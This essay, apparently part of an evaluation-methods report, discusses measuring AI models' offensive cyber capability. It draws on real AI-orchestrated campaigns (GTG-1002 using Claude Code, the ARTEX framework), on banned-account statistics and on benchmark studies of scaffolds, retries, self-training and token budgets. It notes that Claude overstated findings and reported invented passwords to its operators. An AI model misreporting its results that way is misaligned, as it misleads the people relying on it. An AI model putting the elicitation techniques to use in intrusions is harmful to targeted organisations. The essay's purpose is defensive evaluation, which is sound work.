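In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

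As the shortcut would predict, this state team had its own scaffold. Its control code split each attack into small tasks, gave them to Claude sub-agents, and tracked progress over several days. But most of the parts were publicly available. Claude Code is a commercial product, and the scanners, password crackers and other security tools were overwhelmingly open source. The custom part was the software that connected these tools to Claude and coordinated the work. Anthropic describes this development as "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities", but does not say whether the group wrote the software by hand or had a model write it.

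Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness to get into a network, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator's part took five to twenty minutes. People chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting to attacking, and approved what to steal.

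The estimate probably understates how much the operation depended on people. It covers work done during the attacks, so it presumably leaves out the time spent building the framework. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, so its records would not include any planning the operators did in meetings or any stolen passwords they tested with another program.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. According to Anthropic, the operators therefore had to check all claimed results carefully, which a novice might not have been able to do. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, so an evaluator should count the false reports in current runs instead of assuming the 2025 rate.

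For a test that represents a state team, the case supports a fairly generous but realistic set-up, with custom control code, public security tools, and a professional who approves the main steps and checks the results. The best teams could still have more than this, because GTG-1002 used an American company's product and got caught. A team that ran its own models on its own computers would never have appeared in Anthropic's logs.

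### Skill and risk among 832 banned accounts

One spying operation is a poor guide to attackers in general. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the person posed, 35 for what the model could contribute, and 30 for actual or potential impact.

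Eighty per cent of these accounts misused Claude Code, so an off-the-shelf agent is sensible minimum tooling for almost any reference attacker in a test of a commercial model. The true share of attackers who use agents may be lower, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail, and an agent that runs commands probably leaves a fuller record than a chat about hacking.

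Having a model write the tools was also common. The study found 560 accounts, or 67 per cent, using Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most of these people were getting help with preparation, and far fewer had Claude carry out the later stages of a live attack. A scaffold that manages a whole break-in would represent that smaller group much better.

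Technical sophistication correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest. An evaluator could have predicted little about the risk posed by someone's use of Claude from their skill alone. This is a good reason not to assume that unskilled people have weak tools.

It is much weaker evidence that skill makes little difference to whether an attack succeeds. The risk score includes potential harm as well as actual harm, and it is not a success rate. Claude itself graded each person's sophistication, based on their prompts and use of tools, and errors in grading tend to lower a correlation. The standard correction is

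corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in the grades that reflects real differences in skill. If it were 0.6, for example, the correlation would rise from 0.28 to about 0.36, which is still modest. The grading also took account of whether someone's tools were custom-made or standard. That could mark down experts who sensibly use free tools, as GTG-1002 did.

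A larger problem is that every account in the study belonged to somebody Anthropic caught. If the most skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, the sample covers a narrower range of skill than the real population, which would also usually weaken the correlation. The study also covers only Anthropic's customers, so it leaves out people who use other companies' models or run an open one themselves.

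Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding to become what most separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Their best evidence is GTG-1002, which received the maximum score of 100. The group used 30 of the catalogued techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because of how it linked the techniques.

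That is a plausible reading of one case, but it assumes that attackers have to build the scaffold themselves. The data end in March 2026, and by that summer anyone could download a free scaffold that linked techniques together. Having such a scaffold therefore no longer distinguishes dangerous attackers from others, although skill in using it still might.

### When the scaffold became a download

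ARTEX, a public offensive framework, appeared in July 2026. Its developer said it was for authorised security tests. The user has to supply a model and describe a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents then turns the goal into commands and runs them. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates malicious use to August 2026 or earlier. So about ten months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002, anyone could get the kind of control code that the group had custom-built. The two scaffolds do similar jobs, though they may differ a good deal in quality.

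On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about such tools, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine widely available frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Many of the frameworks began as tools for red teaming, in which a company pays people to attack it to find its weaknesses.

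The NCSC named six frameworks. A week later CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, named five in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), and the two lists together contain eight. An evaluator can therefore use official warnings to learn a lot about what attackers are downloading, without searching criminal forums. CISA said it had responded to many incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

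Evaluators should assume that a public framework will stay available to attackers even after its developer withdraws it. ARTEX's developer took down the original on 8 October, but the FBI found that copies, modified versions and a paid edition remained available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news summary, reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them (90 per cent) first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and security testers, so this is not a count of attackers, but it suggests that the tool kept spreading. Similarly, The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that ThreatBook discontinued the public version of its CyberStrikeAI framework after attackers abused it, but independent copies stayed online.

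The framework and the model need separate entries in the list, because ARTEX comes without a model. According to the FBI's alert, Chinese models were the most common in installations that attackers controlled, and one low-cost family was much more common than the rest. These incidents are therefore mainly evidence of what ARTEX can do with cheap models. A company that wants to know what ARTEX could do with the company's own, more capable model has to test them together.

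Some attackers don't pay for the model. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX to steal login credentials for AI services, then using the stolen access to search for more. The money in such a group's profile is a poor guide to how much computing it can use.

State teams download these tools too. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, tried to use ARTEX to reach companies through their software suppliers. According to Greig, Microsoft linked Chinese state-backed hackers to an ARTEX attack on ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. These teams could presumably have built their own tool, but using a free one saves work. Investigators who find ARTEX in a victim's network therefore can't infer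 much about the intruder's skill.

### More targets for experts, more methods for beginners

Official descriptions of what the frameworks add can look contradictory. The NCSC said the tools these agents use provide "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get, but it also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". CISA said the frameworks don't change attackers' methods but increase the speed and scale of attacks. The FBI said they let people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex attacks on many targets at once.

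These statements are consistent once the attacker is specified. A professional already knows how to use the scanners and password crackers, so mainly gains the ability to attack more organisations in the same week. A beginner could always download the same scanners but might not know which to run first or what to do with the output, so a program that chooses and combines the tools makes new kinds of attack possible. An evaluator whose test represents professionals should measure time and the number of targets as well as the share of tasks solved, since a professional's success rate on a single target might barely change.

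The evidence that professionals gain from the tool is better. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (control of an account with special powers) in under three hours. Attackers also used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and stole personal information on about 67,000 people. This case shows that the tool can be part of a serious theft. The alert gives the attackers' motive, which was money, but not their level of skill, so the case doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same.

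The same gap affects the best-known European case. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it on 19 November. A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. Politico reported that the EU institutions' cybersecurity team had identified ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff systems for more than ten days.

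The Commission took several services offline itself as a precaution, so the length of the disruption partly reflects its response, not just the effect of the downloaded tool. Investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission disclosed nothing that indicates whether the attacker was a teenager or an intelligence service. The incident is decent evidence that people use AI tools against well-known government targets, but it gives evaluators almost no evidence about which attackers can do so.

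### Running, repairing and hiding the tool

The most direct report of a beginner succeeding came out the month before ARTEX did. In *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that the agents did all the legwork while the hacker breached 14 companies. If so, off-the-shelf agents were enough, and this person needed no hacking framework. Evaluators should take that possibility seriously, but one news story about one person cannot establish how often beginners succeed. Controlled trials that give novices access to a model are better suited to measuring that.

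Fadilpašić wrote that the same beginner left "a few gaping holes in his work". Other evidence also suggests that someone who can download a tool can't necessarily use it well. Skill in running the tool, repairing it when it fails, and hiding it may still matter.

Running the tool still involves human judgement. According to ThreatRoundup, people choose the targets and supervise the runs. GTG-1002's operators also had to recognise invented results. Operators even seem to have trouble keeping the tool secure while it is running. The FBI's November alert cites researchers who found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the public internet. Some may have been deliberate or harmless, but a careful intruder would probably not leave an attack's controls exposed.

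The case for repair skills is weaker. In one set of intrusions the FBI describes, security software blocked the attackers' attempts to reach the computers that manage a network's accounts. An expert might have seen why and changed the plan, while a beginner would have relied on the agent to do so. But agents can be good at this. The NCSC lists learning instantly from failures among the frameworks' advantages over human attackers who work without them. Coding agents can also fix ordinary software faults, such as a missing library, even when the user doesn't understand the problem. The need for human repair skills may therefore shrink quickly, and an evaluator should test whether it remains by leaving failed runs alone and seeing if the agent recovers.

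The public tools are clearly weak at hiding their activity. The NCSC considers it noisy and easy to detect, and the FBI agrees that the traffic can set off alerts. Some attackers haven't removed the tool's name. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) tells defenders that the word "artex" may appear in network traffic and file names, although it warns that attackers may disguise such traces.

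This noise is a much bigger problem for a spy with one target than for a thief with thousands. Speed can partly make up for it, since an alert is of little use if the intruder finishes before anyone reads it. The NCSC adds that future frameworks may be stealthier, in which case a beginner could get that stealth by downloading one.

So the shortcut is still true of skilled teams, although they now have less to build. It needs revising for novices, because a novice who cannot build a scaffold may still be able to get a good one. An evaluator should stop counting general control code, standard tools and sub-agents as hidden help when a public framework does the same job. In a test that represents a novice, hints about a particular target, expert corrections during the run and careful checking of results are still likely to be hidden help, as is stealth if the test has defenders.

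### Gaps in the incident reports

Incident reports are good evidence that attackers have a tool, but much weaker evidence of how well it works, partly because they rarely count failures. Fourteen breached companies would mean a success rate of 70 per cent if the beginner attacked 20 companies, but 0.7 per cent if he attacked 2,000. For GTG-1002, Anthropic unusually gives the number of targets, roughly 30, but says only that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

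Even reported successes can be uncertain. In its 13 November alert, the FBI said the ConnectWise attack had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of the customers' clients. A version of the alert reproduced six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers instead to "attempted sign-ins" to those clients. An evaluator who relied on the first wording would have recorded more than 2,250 successes where there may have been only attempts.

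Official warnings also leave out much that a profile needs. The FBI's December announcement did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). There may be good security reasons for this, but without the attackers' identities nobody can sort the incidents by skill.

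Known cases also under-represent attackers who avoid detection. Suppose 100 novices and 100 skilled teams use AI agents, and defenders identify 80 of the novices but only 20 of the teams. Novices would then make up 80 per cent of the known cases but only half of the real ones, and the typical scaffold would look cruder and easier to detect than it is. An evaluator who copied its features into a test meant to represent a state team would draw out less of the model's capability than that team could.

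Incidents are least informative about how much of the damage the scaffold caused. The frameworks spread while models were getting better and, probably, more people were trying to use them, so a rise in attacks after July 2026 could come from any of these changes. Even a very detailed record does not solve this problem. McCarthy and Ramati describe one attack from both sides, using the victim's evidence and the attacker's leaked logs. Researchers can learn from logs like these what the operator asked for and where the agent went wrong, but not what the same person would have achieved with the same model and a plain coding agent.

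An evaluator can still use incidents to fill in the list of scaffold parts, as long as each entry records its date and the kind of evidence behind it. "Public since July 2026, and several governments report attackers using it" is enough to call a framework attainable for a novice with a computer and some money. "One news story describes a beginner succeeding" justifies a question mark in the note on whether the novice could use it. The date matters because an evaluator who completed the list in June 2026 could reasonably have marked a multi-agent attack framework as doubtful for a novice, and that entry would have been wrong by the end of August.

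## Fitting the scaffold and budget to the attacker

Once an evaluator knows which scaffold parts each attacker could get, the evaluator combines them into several set-ups, from a plain agent to a heavily engineered one, and runs the same model on the same tasks in each.

### Four set-ups for one model

| Set-up | Attackers it can represent | What the evaluator must leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf agent with plain prompts | A novice with an account | The agent's settings, and any hint about how to attack |
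| Public offensive framework at default settings | A novice who can install software, or a criminal in a hurry | The framework's own prompts and tools |
| Team-built scaffold | A criminal group or a state team | The test tasks, until the scaffold is finished |
| Team-built scaffold with further training or automated improvement | A group that also has AI engineers | The test tasks, until the training is finished |

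An evaluator can work through the four like this.

1. Fix the version of the model, the tasks, the starting position and the scoring. Set some tasks aside for practice and keep the rest for the test.
2. Ask somebody who has not seen the solutions to write a plain prompt, and run the off-the-shelf agent with it.
3. Install the public framework from its own instructions, connect the same model, and change nothing else.
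4. Give engineers a fixed number of days to build a scaffold, using only the practice tasks. Record their hours.
5. Spend a fixed sum on training or automated improvement, again using only the practice tasks.
6. Run every set-up on the test tasks with the same token budget. Then run each one with the budget in its attacker's profile.

Step 6 requires two sets of runs. Runs with equal budgets isolate the effect of the scaffold, while runs with the budgets in the profiles give the scores that each attacker might really get. Suppose a plain agent solves 30 per cent of the tasks with 10 million tokens, and a framework with several sub-agents solves 45 per cent with 40 million. If the plain agent solves 42 per cent with 40 million tokens, most of the gain came from the extra tokens, and an attacker could get that part without the framework.

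The natural estimate of A(*a*), the attacker's best score with the model, is the highest score among the set-ups that attacker can attain. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate A(*a*), so the evaluator should run the highest-scoring set-up again and use the second result.

The noise can be considerable on a cyber range, where one attempt may take hours. In May 2026, AISI reported that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10. If these had been two scaffolds for one model, an evaluator could not have been confident that the first was better. Two equally good scaffolds, each with a 45 per cent chance of success per attempt, would differ by at least three successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. CTFs are quicker to repeat, so they are often better for comparing scaffolds.

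### What an attacker could do with $36 of computing

The fourth set-up sounds as if it belongs to governments. Wei and colleagues tested how much improvement a small budget could buy. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, inside a public scaffold called the NYU CTF Agent. The imagined attacker could change the agent but could not consult an expert or use a stronger model. This attacker had five freedoms:

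1. **Repeated sampling.** The agent starts the task again from the beginning, up to *k* times.
2. **Longer runs.** The attacker raises *N*, the number of exchanges the agent may have with the target before it has to stop.
3. **Iterative prompt refinement.** After a failed run, the model reads the record of the failure and writes new advice into the prompt for the next try.
4. **Self-training.** The agent attempts practice tasks, and the attacker trains the model further on the successful runs.
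5. **Iterative workflow refinement.** The model proposes a new scaffold, the attacker tests it on practice tasks, and the model uses the result to propose another.

The first three use computing while the agent is attacking, and the last two use it beforehand.

Wei and colleagues tested the first two freedoms on three sets of CTFs: InterCode, NYU CTF (200 tasks), and Cybench (40 tasks from four competitions). More attempts and longer runs raised success on all three, with diminishing returns. The other experiments used only InterCode. They removed 10 broken tasks from its original 100 and split the rest into 54 for practice and 36 for testing, both with a similar mix of difficulty.

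Their measure of success was pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts solves a task. They usually ran each task *k*₀ = 12 times. If *c* of those runs succeeded, then

pass@*k* = the average over all tasks of [1 − C(*k*₀ − *c*, *k*) / C(*k*₀, *k*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the 12 would all be failures. For a task that the agent solved in 3 of 12 runs, pass@1 is 25 per cent. Pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75 per cent. The agent is no better at the task in the second case, but it has had four tries. The formula assumes separate attempts, so it does not work for prompt refinement, where each try builds on the last. There, Wei and colleagues simply counted the tasks that the agent solved within *k* tries.

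The unimproved agent, with 20 exchanges per run, had a pass@1 of 58 per cent on the 36 test tasks. The budget for improving the agent was eight hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, rented for less than $36 in total. The best method raised the score by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, to above 81 per cent.

| Freedom | What the computing bought | Result on InterCode |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Up to 33 attempts at each task in 8 hours | A significant gain, with each further attempt adding less |
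| Longer runs | 40 exchanges per run for 2.5 hours | Single-attempt success stopped rising at 40 exchanges |
| Prompt refinement | Up to 15 tries at each task in 8 hours | The largest gain, ahead of plain repetition |
| Self-training | One full cycle in 7.1 hours | A gain on unseen tasks from only 33 successful practice runs |
| Workflow refinement | About 2.1 hours a round, plus 1.3 hours for the final test | Better scaffolds overall, but erratic results from round to round |

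Two of the methods had side effects. During longer runs, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. Self-training for five passes through the data helped at every value of *k*, but ten passes made the model's attempts more alike, so retrying helped less.

The headline gain of 40 per cent compares one attempt by the original agent with many attempts by the improved one, so some of the gain comes from the extra attempts. An evaluator who attributed all of it to a better scaffold would overstate the scaffold's effect.

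Wei and colleagues argue that these methods could help less sophisticated attackers because none of them needs expert knowledge. That is convincing for the first three methods. Repeating or lengthening a run takes only money and a changed setting, and the prompt-refining loop is a short program that a model could probably write.

It is less convincing for self-training. The attacker needs a model that allows further training, practice tasks that resemble the target, and someone who can run a training job and notice when it goes wrong. The $36 also leaves out wages and any failed experiments. Published code removes some of this work, as it does for other parts of a scaffold, but finding good practice tasks for a particular company's network would still be difficult. The experiment avoided this problem because its practice and test tasks came from the same school competition.

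The experiment's numbers are now out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94 per cent of a version of InterCode in February 2026 with a basic agent, so a gain of 40 per cent is no longer possible there. The finding that longer runs help has held up on harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten newer models on 71 CTFs, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per run, and all ten were still improving when the budget ran out. The levelling-off at 40 exchanges was probably due in large part to a weak model that kept repeating itself.

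Neither that work nor AISI's range experiments trained the models further, so they don't settle whether self-training would add as much to a model from late 2026. A strong model has fewer simple mistakes to unlearn, but it produces more successful runs to learn from. A company that plans to publish a model's weights should test this directly.

### When retries are fair

Pass@*k* suits a target that the attacker can reset, such as a copy of a stolen file, but not a live network that may lock the attacker out after a few failures. For live targets, Wei and colleagues therefore set *k* to 1 and let the attacker improve the agent only before or during that single run.

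This ruled out repeated sampling and prompt refinement, which had worked so well. Self-training and workflow refinement were still available, but they used most of the budget before the attack began. Wei and colleagues conclude that an attacker with little computing power gains mainly from methods used during the attack, and that these are typically feasible only against targets that reset.

Setting *k* to 1 assumes stricter defences than some real networks have, since defenders miss some failed attempts. On the task with a 25 per cent chance of success per attempt (*p* = 0.25), an attacker who is shut out after any failure has a 25 per cent chance overall. If defenders notice only half the failures (*q* = 0.5), the formula for a persistent spy, *S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*), gives 40 per cent.

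Many attacks have a part that resets and a part that doesn't. An attacker might study a copy of some software in private, then use what they found against a live server. The evaluator can score these stages separately. Suppose four private tries give a 75 per cent chance of finding a weakness, and the live stage works 60 per cent of the time. If the stages are independent and the live server allows one try, the overall chance is

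0.75 × 0.60 = 45 per cent.

If the attacker also had four free tries at the live stage, the figure would be 73 per cent, and the extra 28 points would come entirely from that unrealistic rule.

Resetting a range between attempts also prevents one attempt from benefiting from another's progress. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model used progress that a different model had already made against the same target, which saved it time and money. Real attackers can sometimes do this too, if a victim has not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. Unless the test is meant to represent that situation, each attempt should start with a clean copy of the range.

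### What more tokens add

The token budget is the easiest part of a set-up to change, and it can make a large difference. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges: The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

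Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget. If *T* is the number of tokens, then

steps completed ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *T*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds *b* steps, and each doubling adds about 0.3*b*. If a tenfold increase takes an agent from 10 steps to 16, for example, doubling the budget adds just under two steps. A rich attacker therefore gets further than a poor one, but each additional step costs more than the one before.

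A newer model helped much more than a bigger budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. The best single run in the study completed 22 steps, which AISI equated to about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack. Within months, models were finishing The Last Ones. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

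AISI saw no levelling-off in the first study. McFadyen and colleagues, whose data on The Last Ones included newer models, found that three of the five were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

McFadyen and colleagues used a simple scaffold, in which an agent with a shell and Python alternates between reasoning and using a tool, and summarises its earlier work when the conversation gets too long. They chose simple methods, without engineering the scaffold for each benchmark, to measure the minimum that extra computing adds. Public software, including AISI's Inspect, supplies agents of this kind. A novice could therefore have a similar scaffold, and running it for longer mainly requires more money.

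An evaluator can use the same runs to check whether a budget was big enough. McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the score is still rising at the limit:

growth at the limit = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2.

If an agent had solved 60 per cent of the tasks by 25 million tokens and 63 per cent by 50 million, the growth would be about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 point as weak growth. In a test meant to represent a state team, growth of 10 points would suggest that the budget is too small. For a novice who can't afford more than 50 million tokens, the 63 per cent score is still the right one to report.

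How an attacker divides the tokens also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found, in experiments on subjects other than hacking, that splitting a fixed budget among several separate attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works in a lasting environment and builds on what it has done. Hacking a network is also this kind of task, so an attacker may often get more from one long attempt than from several short ones. This is only indirect evidence, because they didn't run that comparison on the hacking tasks.

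### What an attempt costs

An attacker's budget is in money rather than tokens, and the price of a token varies widely between models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on a range. The table compares these with the typical cost of solving Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. It also shows how many complete attempts an attacker at RAND's lowest level could buy with $1,000, the most they can spend on an operation.

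| Model | Range | Cost per attempt | Attempts for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100-million-token range test | $1.19 | 840 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100-million-token range test | $46 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | 100-million-token range test | $85 | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy (median) | $168 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy (median) | $429 | 2 |

The often-quoted $50 for Zero Energy was the cost of the fastest run. The median cost is a better figure for a budget, and using it cuts the number of attempts the weakest attacker could afford from 20 to 5. Five attempts are still plenty against a target that the model beats every time.

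At these prices, a 100-million-token budget no longer represents only a rich attacker. Someone with a few hundred dollars could pay for an attempt or two with any model in the table except GPT-6 Astra, where one attempt might use up the whole sum. A novice and a criminal group differ more in how many attempts and targets they can pay for.

Cheap attempts are valuable only if some of them succeed. If each attempt costs *m* dollars and has a chance *p* of success, then

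expected cost per success = *m* / *p*.

A model that costs $85 per attempt and succeeds 30 per cent of the time costs about $283 per success. One that costs $1.19 per attempt and succeeds only 1 per cent of the time costs $119 per success. The second model might suit a ransomware gang with thousands of possible victims, but not a spy with one target, who could hardly make 100 attempts unnoticed. Two attackers facing the same prices may therefore choose different models as well as different budgets.

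An evaluator can estimate success at several budgets from one set of runs. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran agents on Cybench with a limit of $2.10 per challenge, then worked out which challenges each agent had solved at lower spending. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model, the success rate was 76.1 per cent at $0.80 and 86.4 per cent at $2.10. This works because the agents did not know their budget. An attacker with only $0.80 might tell the agent to hurry, so the 76.1 per cent figure may slightly understate that attacker's success.

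### Time, information and access

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run, 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time. The test illustrates how the less visible parts of a set-up determine which attacker a result represents.

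Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the only information the agents received was their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. They had an ordinary security-testing machine connected to the network but no login details. The models devised their own experiments and built or repaired tools along the way, and no person steered the attack. A novice could have written the objective, so the prompt contained little or no hidden help.

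The starting position was more generous because a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services that AISI had meant them to work towards. Thesis9 reports that AISI described this as effectively starting from assumed compromise, as if the attacker already had a foothold. That would suit an insider or a gang that had bought access. AISI plans to test starts outside and inside the network separately, which would show readers what each kind of attacker could do.

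A short time limit can unintentionally exclude attackers who would have longer. The median run took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Even RAND's lowest level of attacker has several days, but a 24-hour limit would have turned at least 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes into failures. Longer attacks also give defenders more time to respond. Zero Energy's computers had automated protection, but nobody was watching for alerts, so a slow attack carried no extra risk.

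The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra consumed 73.1 million tokens, which is different from the token limit. AISI noted that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. To judge who could repeat them, a reader needs to know the scaffold as well as the token use. If the agent was a simple loop like the one used on The Last Ones, a novice's main obstacle would be getting the model without its safeguards. If engineers had tuned the scaffold to attack networks of this kind, some of the score could come from their hidden help.

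Access to a model without its safeguards can matter more than the scaffold and budget together. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, whereas Kassianik and colleagues tested commercial models with the safeguards on. In their tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4 per cent of Cybench because it refused in 90.6 per cent of attempts. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 attempts and scored zero. The older GPT-5.5 refused only seven times and solved 94.1 per cent, at $1.16 per solved challenge.

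The score of 9.4 per cent clearly understates GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, since The Decoder reports that the model nearly completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests. The score may be a fair estimate of what a casual user who gives up at the first refusal could achieve. It is too low for a more persistent attacker, who might try again after a refusal, because the test ended each attempt as soon as it detected one. An evaluator should therefore report refusals separately from failures and say whether the attacker could get a vetted account or the model's weights. Otherwise a company could mistake good safeguards for a weak model and publish the weights.

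### The same model in two scaffolds

To measure what a scaffold contributes, the evaluator has to keep the model the same. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* offers a rare comparison of this kind on a live organisation's network. Its purpose-built scaffold, ARTEMIS, is a different tool from ARTEX. As the first section explained, GPT-5 outperformed half of the human testers when it ran in ARTEMIS but only two when it ran in Codex, so the difference came from the set-up.

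Before December 2025, only a team with the time and skill to build something similar could have had the better scaffold. Then the researchers released ARTEMIS publicly to help defenders, and anyone who could install it and pay for the model could use it too. The higher result therefore included hidden help that a novice would not have had in November 2025 but could mostly download by January 2026. An evaluator who represents a novice with Codex alone would now risk under-elicitation.

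That conclusion assumes that a novice could run ARTEMIS about as well as its developers did. The experiment can't confirm this, and it was too small for proper statistical tests. The conditions also helped the attackers in one way, because the organisation's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The time limit worked against them, since participants had up to ten hours of active work, while most professional tests last one or two weeks. A criminal group with months to spend could do better with either scaffold if it avoided detection.

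The workflow experiment by Wei and colleagues is a second comparison of this kind, in which the model stayed the same and only the scaffold changed. Because the model wrote the new scaffolds itself, an attacker using this method wouldn't need a security engineer. They would need practice tasks, a few hours of computing, and enough programming skill to run the search. A machine-learning student with no hacking experience could do this.

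People designed ARTEMIS for professional-style security testing, so its advantage over Codex includes their knowledge of how to do that work. The search by Wei and colleagues used only the model's own ideas and its scores on practice tasks. If both methods produced equally good scaffolds, the search would be more worrying, because unskilled attackers could benefit without anyone publishing anything. The search gave only noisy improvements with a 2024 model, but a current model would probably do better. An evaluator can test this by including the same kind of search in the fourth set-up.

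### Signs of a bad match

If a scaffold does very well on the practice tasks and much worse on new ones, engineers have probably fitted it to particular problems. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. An engineer sees the agent fail, adds a line to the prompt about the mistake, and repeats this for a week. By the end, the prompt is partly a list of hints. If the engineer was working on the test tasks, the score partly reflects knowledge that no attacker would have about a new target.

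The division of InterCode into practice and test tasks protects against this. If nobody set tasks aside, the evaluator can write new ones and run both the finished engineered scaffold and the off-the-shelf agent on them. If both do worse, the new tasks may be harder, or the model may have seen solutions to the old ones during training. If only the engineered scaffold does worse, the prompts are the more likely cause.

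Prompt refinement in the experiment by Wei and colleagues also adapted prompts to the test tasks, but it did so fairly. The model rewrote the prompts using only its own failed attempts, and the attacker was allowed to reset the target. A person rewriting the prompts after reading the official solution would have had an advantage that the attacker lacked.

Scoring rules can obscure how many attempts an agent needed. A paper might say that an agent "solved" a network when it succeeded once in ten attempts. That is a pass@10 result, and a real target might not allow a second try. The number of answers allowed within a run matters too. In their main experiments, on subjects other than hacking, McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem do no harm, but 998 wrong passwords on a live system would usually lock the account. If a paper reports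 the number of successes and attempts, as AISI did with 6 of 10, readers can work out the success rate for the number of tries their attacker would get.

The opposite mistake is to run a weak default scaffold and label the result "state actor". An evaluator short of time may be tempted to do this, particularly when the score is reassuringly low. The run records usually show problems that a state team would quickly notice and fix. Many runs stop at the token limit while the score is still climbing, or the agent spends hours repeating a command that has already failed.

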